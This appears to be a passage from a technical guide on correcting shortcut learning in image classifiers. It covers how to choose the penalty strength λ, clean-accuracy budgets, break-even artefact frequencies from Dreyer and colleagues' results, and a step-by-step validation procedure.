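The estimates are least accurate when the spurious correlation is strong. The table shows estimates for three datasets where the true effect is zero. The match rate is the share of examples in which the spurious attribute agrees with the feature it is correlated with, so 50% means no correlation.

| Dataset | Estimate at a 50% match | Estimate at a 99% match |
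|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, all causes recorded | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, one cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Rotated digits | −0.01 | 0.31 |

An estimate of 0.70 trains the network to change its output by 0.70 when the spurious attribute changes. Raising R then moves the network's reliance on the attribute towards 0.70 instead of zero. Even so, Kumar and colleagues report that their method reduced sensitivity to the spurious attribute more than competing methods did and kept average group accuracy at least comparable to that of ordinary training.

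The method still requires someone to choose a strength, R. Kumar and colleagues selected their models by overall validation accuracy, which can favour a small R for the same reason it favours a small λ. The method also needs attribute labels and altered copies of the inputs. For a set of tweets, GPT-3 produced these copies by rewriting the text to change cues about the author's race.

Kumar and colleagues also give no guarantee for data in which the label causes the input. Many medical images are like this, because a disease changes what an X-ray shows. For such data, it is better to use a causal estimate to check a doctor's judgement that a feature is spurious than to replace that judgement.

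### Setting a budget for clean accuracy

A developer with both clean and shifted validation images can decide in advance how far the correction may lower clean accuracy, then choose the λ with the highest shifted accuracy among those that stay within that limit.

Dreyer and colleagues' results for EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions show how the budget affects the choice, although they compare two penalties instead of two values of λ.

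| Correction | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 83.1% | 68.7% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.7% | 75.6% |

With a budget of 2 points, the developer would choose the input-gradient penalty. With a budget of 6 points, RR-ClArC would win.

The budget should apply to clean accuracy, because successful corrections often lower in-distribution accuracy. At an accuracy of about 80%, a clean validation set of 400 images has a standard error of 2 points, so it is too small to enforce a 1-point budget reliably. A fixed budget also doesn't reflect how often the artefact will appear in use, which determines whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile.

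### How common must the artefact be?

If a share q of the inputs in use carries the artefact, expected accuracy is:

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × shifted accuracy

The correction raises expected accuracy when q is above a break-even point:

q = loss of clean accuracy / (loss of clean accuracy + gain in shifted accuracy)

For EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions, RR-ClArC loses 5.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 12.7 points of shifted accuracy. The gain offsets the loss when 5.5/18.2, or about 30%, of inputs are shifted. The table gives this break-even point for all 12 of Dreyer and colleagues' cases.

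| Dataset | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, timestamp | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Bone Age X-rays, brightness | 0% | 13% | 2% |
| Skin lesions, hidden message | 8% | 19% | 30% |
| CelebA, collar | 1% | 6% | 19% |

In eight of the 12 cases, the correction is worthwhile if fewer than one input in ten carries the artefact. These estimates are rough. If the measured accuracies are independent, the 95% range for the 30% figure is about 21% to 39%.

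Each break-even point also applies only to the λ that the researchers selected. A milder correction may outperform no correction at a lower q. On the same skin lesions, no correction is best when q is below 16%, the input-gradient penalty is best between 16% and 39%, and RR-ClArC is best above 39%. Repeating this calculation for every λ in a search gives the best penalty strength for each value of q.

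The formula assumes that the artefact appears in all classes, as it does in the shifted test sets for the three inserted artefacts. If the artefact still accompanies its original class in deployment, the uncorrected network will be more accurate than it was on those test sets, and the break-even point will be higher. A developer should estimate both how often the artefact will occur and in which classes.

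### Correcting below the break-even point

Expected accuracy is an average, and the artefact may affect some people much more than others. Suppose 10% of the skin photographs come from one clinic whose camera adds the artefact to every image. RR-ClArC would lower overall accuracy from 82.1% to 78.4% but raise accuracy at that clinic from 62.9% to 75.6%. A developer who wants the system to work acceptably at every clinic might accept the lower average.

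Some errors also do more harm than others. If an error on an image with the artefact is k times as costly as other errors, the break-even point becomes:

q = loss of clean accuracy / (loss of clean accuracy + k × gain in shifted accuracy)

With k = 5, the 30% figure falls to 8%. A high k is plausible when the shortcut makes the model miss disease, as the coloured patches did in Nauta and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment. The same reasoning can favour less correction if the additional errors on clean images are the dangerous ones, so the developer should count missed cases and false alarms separately.

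The value of q may also be unknown or change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Depending on q, the uncorrected EfficientNet-B0's accuracy could range from 62.9% to 84.2%, while the corrected network's stays between 75.6% and 78.7%. For a medical system that nobody can monitor closely, the narrower range may justify losing several points of average accuracy.

### A procedure for choosing λ

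1. **Set aside the final test data.** They should include clean images and images that break the shortcut, with confounder labels and preferably at least 100 images in each group. Nobody should use them until λ is fixed.

2. **Write down the choice rule before training.** For example, the rule could be to maximise expected accuracy at q = 10%, provided that clean accuracy falls by no more than 2 points and worst-group accuracy is at least 70%. If several values of λ are within one standard error of the best, the smallest is a sensible choice.

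3. **Search on a logarithmic scale.** The λ that makes the two loss terms equal is a good centre for the grid. Steps of a factor of 10, from a thousandth of that value to a thousand times it, give seven settings. If the best one is at the edge, the grid should be extended, and otherwise a finer search can follow around it. The comparison must include λ = 0 with the same sampling, weight decay and amount of training.

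4. **Train with several random seeds.** Three seeds for seven values of λ and for λ = 0 require 24 runs. Five seeds are better if the results vary widely. Extra seeds show how much training varies, but they don't make up for a small validation set.

5. **Plot accuracy, confounder relevance and explanation quality against λ.** The accuracy plot should show clean and shifted accuracy separately, or each group if the confounder is always present. Relevance should come from a newly calculated concept direction or from an explanation method that the penalty did not use. If relevance falls but shifted accuracy does not rise, the penalty may have changed only the explanations. If clean and shifted accuracy both fall, λ is probably past the turning point.

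6. **Apply the rule and run the final test once.** If the result is disappointing and the developer goes back to change λ, those test images have become validation data, and the next final test needs new ones.

If no images break the shortcut and nobody can make any, matching the loss terms is the best starting point. The developer can then check that the penalty reduces confounder relevance without a large fall in accuracy, but can't tell how the network will behave when the shortcut fails.
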